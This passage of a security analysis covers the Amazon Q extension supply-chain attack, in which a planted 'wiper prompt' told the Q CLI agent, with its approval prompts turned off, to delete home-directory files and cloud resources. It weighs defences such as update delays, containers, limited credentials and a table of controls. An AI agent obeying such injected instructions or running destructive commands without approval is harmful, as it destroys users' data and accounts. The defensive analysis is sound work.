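To catch the wiper prompt, such tests would have had to start from the finished package, with the Q CLI installed and signed in, rather than cover only the prompts Amazon knew about. Even then, a test that looked only for deleted files would have passed, because the faulty command would have kept the agent from starting.

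Any program running as the user could start the Q CLI agent and turn off its approval prompts in the same command. The designers could instead have required the user to enable unattended use beforehand, in a setting protected by an administrator's password. The agent would then have stopped at its first shell command because nobody was there to approve it. The Nx malware, which used the same options a month later, would have faced the same restriction.

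Companies have good reasons to run agents unattended on build servers, and they would have to configure each machine. Some developers would enable unattended use once and leave it on. The control also protects only against attacks that go through the agent. Code with the user's permissions can delete files directly or call the AWS CLI, so the control would have stopped the wiper prompt but not a conventional wiper.

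### What users can do

The simplest precaution is to wait before installing updates. William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had windows of opportunity of less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). A seven-day delay would have avoided those eight. VS Code's delay is much shorter, but users can now change it, according to Neowin's *Microsoft updates Visual Studio Code with easier language model discovery*.

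Even a two-hour delay would be enough to stop some attacks. In May 2026, a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension, was on the Marketplace for 18 minutes, according to Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026). In that time, it infected a GitHub employee's computer. The attacker reached 3,800 internal repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*. Microsoft introduced the delay about two weeks later.

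Version 1.84.0 was the newest release for about 31.5 hours. With a 12-hour delay, automatic updates could have installed the version during only

31.5 − 12 = 19.5 hours.

A two-hour delay would have left 29.5 hours of exposure, and a three-day delay would have left none. The same delay would also have held back the clean version for people who had received the bad one. It is unclear whether Amazon would have been among the trusted publishers whose updates skip the delay.

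Delays also postpone real security fixes, an objection that Willison, a software developer, noted when discussing Woodruff's proposal. They also rely on somebody finding the problem during the wait. If everyone waited a week and nobody inspected new releases, the attack would happen a week later. In practice, automated scanners start checking new releases immediately, and release delays have become common. Willison (2026) quoted GitHub's announcement that Dependabot, its tool for proposing library updates, now waits at least three days by default.

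Companies can also choose which extensions their developers may install. VS Code supports private marketplaces for this, and Microsoft's *Visual Studio Administrator?* (2026) announced a preview of the same feature for Visual Studio, its larger development program. Most administrators would have approved Amazon Q because it was a well-known product from a large company, so a private marketplace would have helped only if they also held back new versions.

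Another option is to run the editor in a container or virtual machine that holds only the current project. The wiper prompt instructed the agent to start with the home directory, which would have held little to delete in a container. This protection fails if developers copy their cloud keys into the container, as they often do for convenience, because the agent can then reach their cloud accounts.

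Limited cloud credentials would have protected the most valuable targets. A developer who mostly reads logs can use a key that can't delete anything, and one who needs to create and remove servers can do so in a test account. Backups belong in an account that the developer's everyday credentials can't reach. These measures don't protect files on the laptop, which need a separate backup.

### The controls compared

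Nobody has rerun the attack with these controls in place, so the effects below are inferences. The last column gives the reported facts behind each inference.

| Link in the chain | Control | Inferred effect on this attack | Reported basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBuild runs a stranger's code | Approval before the build | Stops the theft, unless a maintainer approves the bad code | AWS's account of the theft |
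| The intruder steals a token | Read-only token | Stops any change to the repository | AWS's account of the theft |
| The intruder steals a token | Short-lived token | Forces the intruder to act quickly | The hacker's dates, which are unconfirmed |
| The downloader enters the main branch | Approval by two people, without exemptions | Stops it, unless the token has administrator rights or the reviewers miss it | Direct commit in Zenity Labs' timeline |
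| The build fetches the prompt | Tags that nobody can move | Almost none | The order of events in the same timeline |
| The build fetches the prompt | Packaging without network access | Stops this downloader | The downloader's code |
| The build fetches the prompt | Provenance attestation alone | None | The downloader was in the official source |
| Amazon publishes the package | Comparison with the reviewed source | Probably exposes the altered startup file | The replacement of that file |
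| Amazon publishes the package | Log of programs started in a sandbox | Probably exposes the attempt to start the Q CLI | Amazon's CVE entry |
| VS Code installs the update | Staged rollout or delayed updates | Fewer computers receive it | Release times |
| The extension starts the agent | Unattended mode that other programs cannot enable | Stops the wiper prompt, but not an ordinary wiper | The options in the injected command |
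| The agent deletes data | Limited cloud credentials | Protects cloud resources, but not local files | The text of the prompt |
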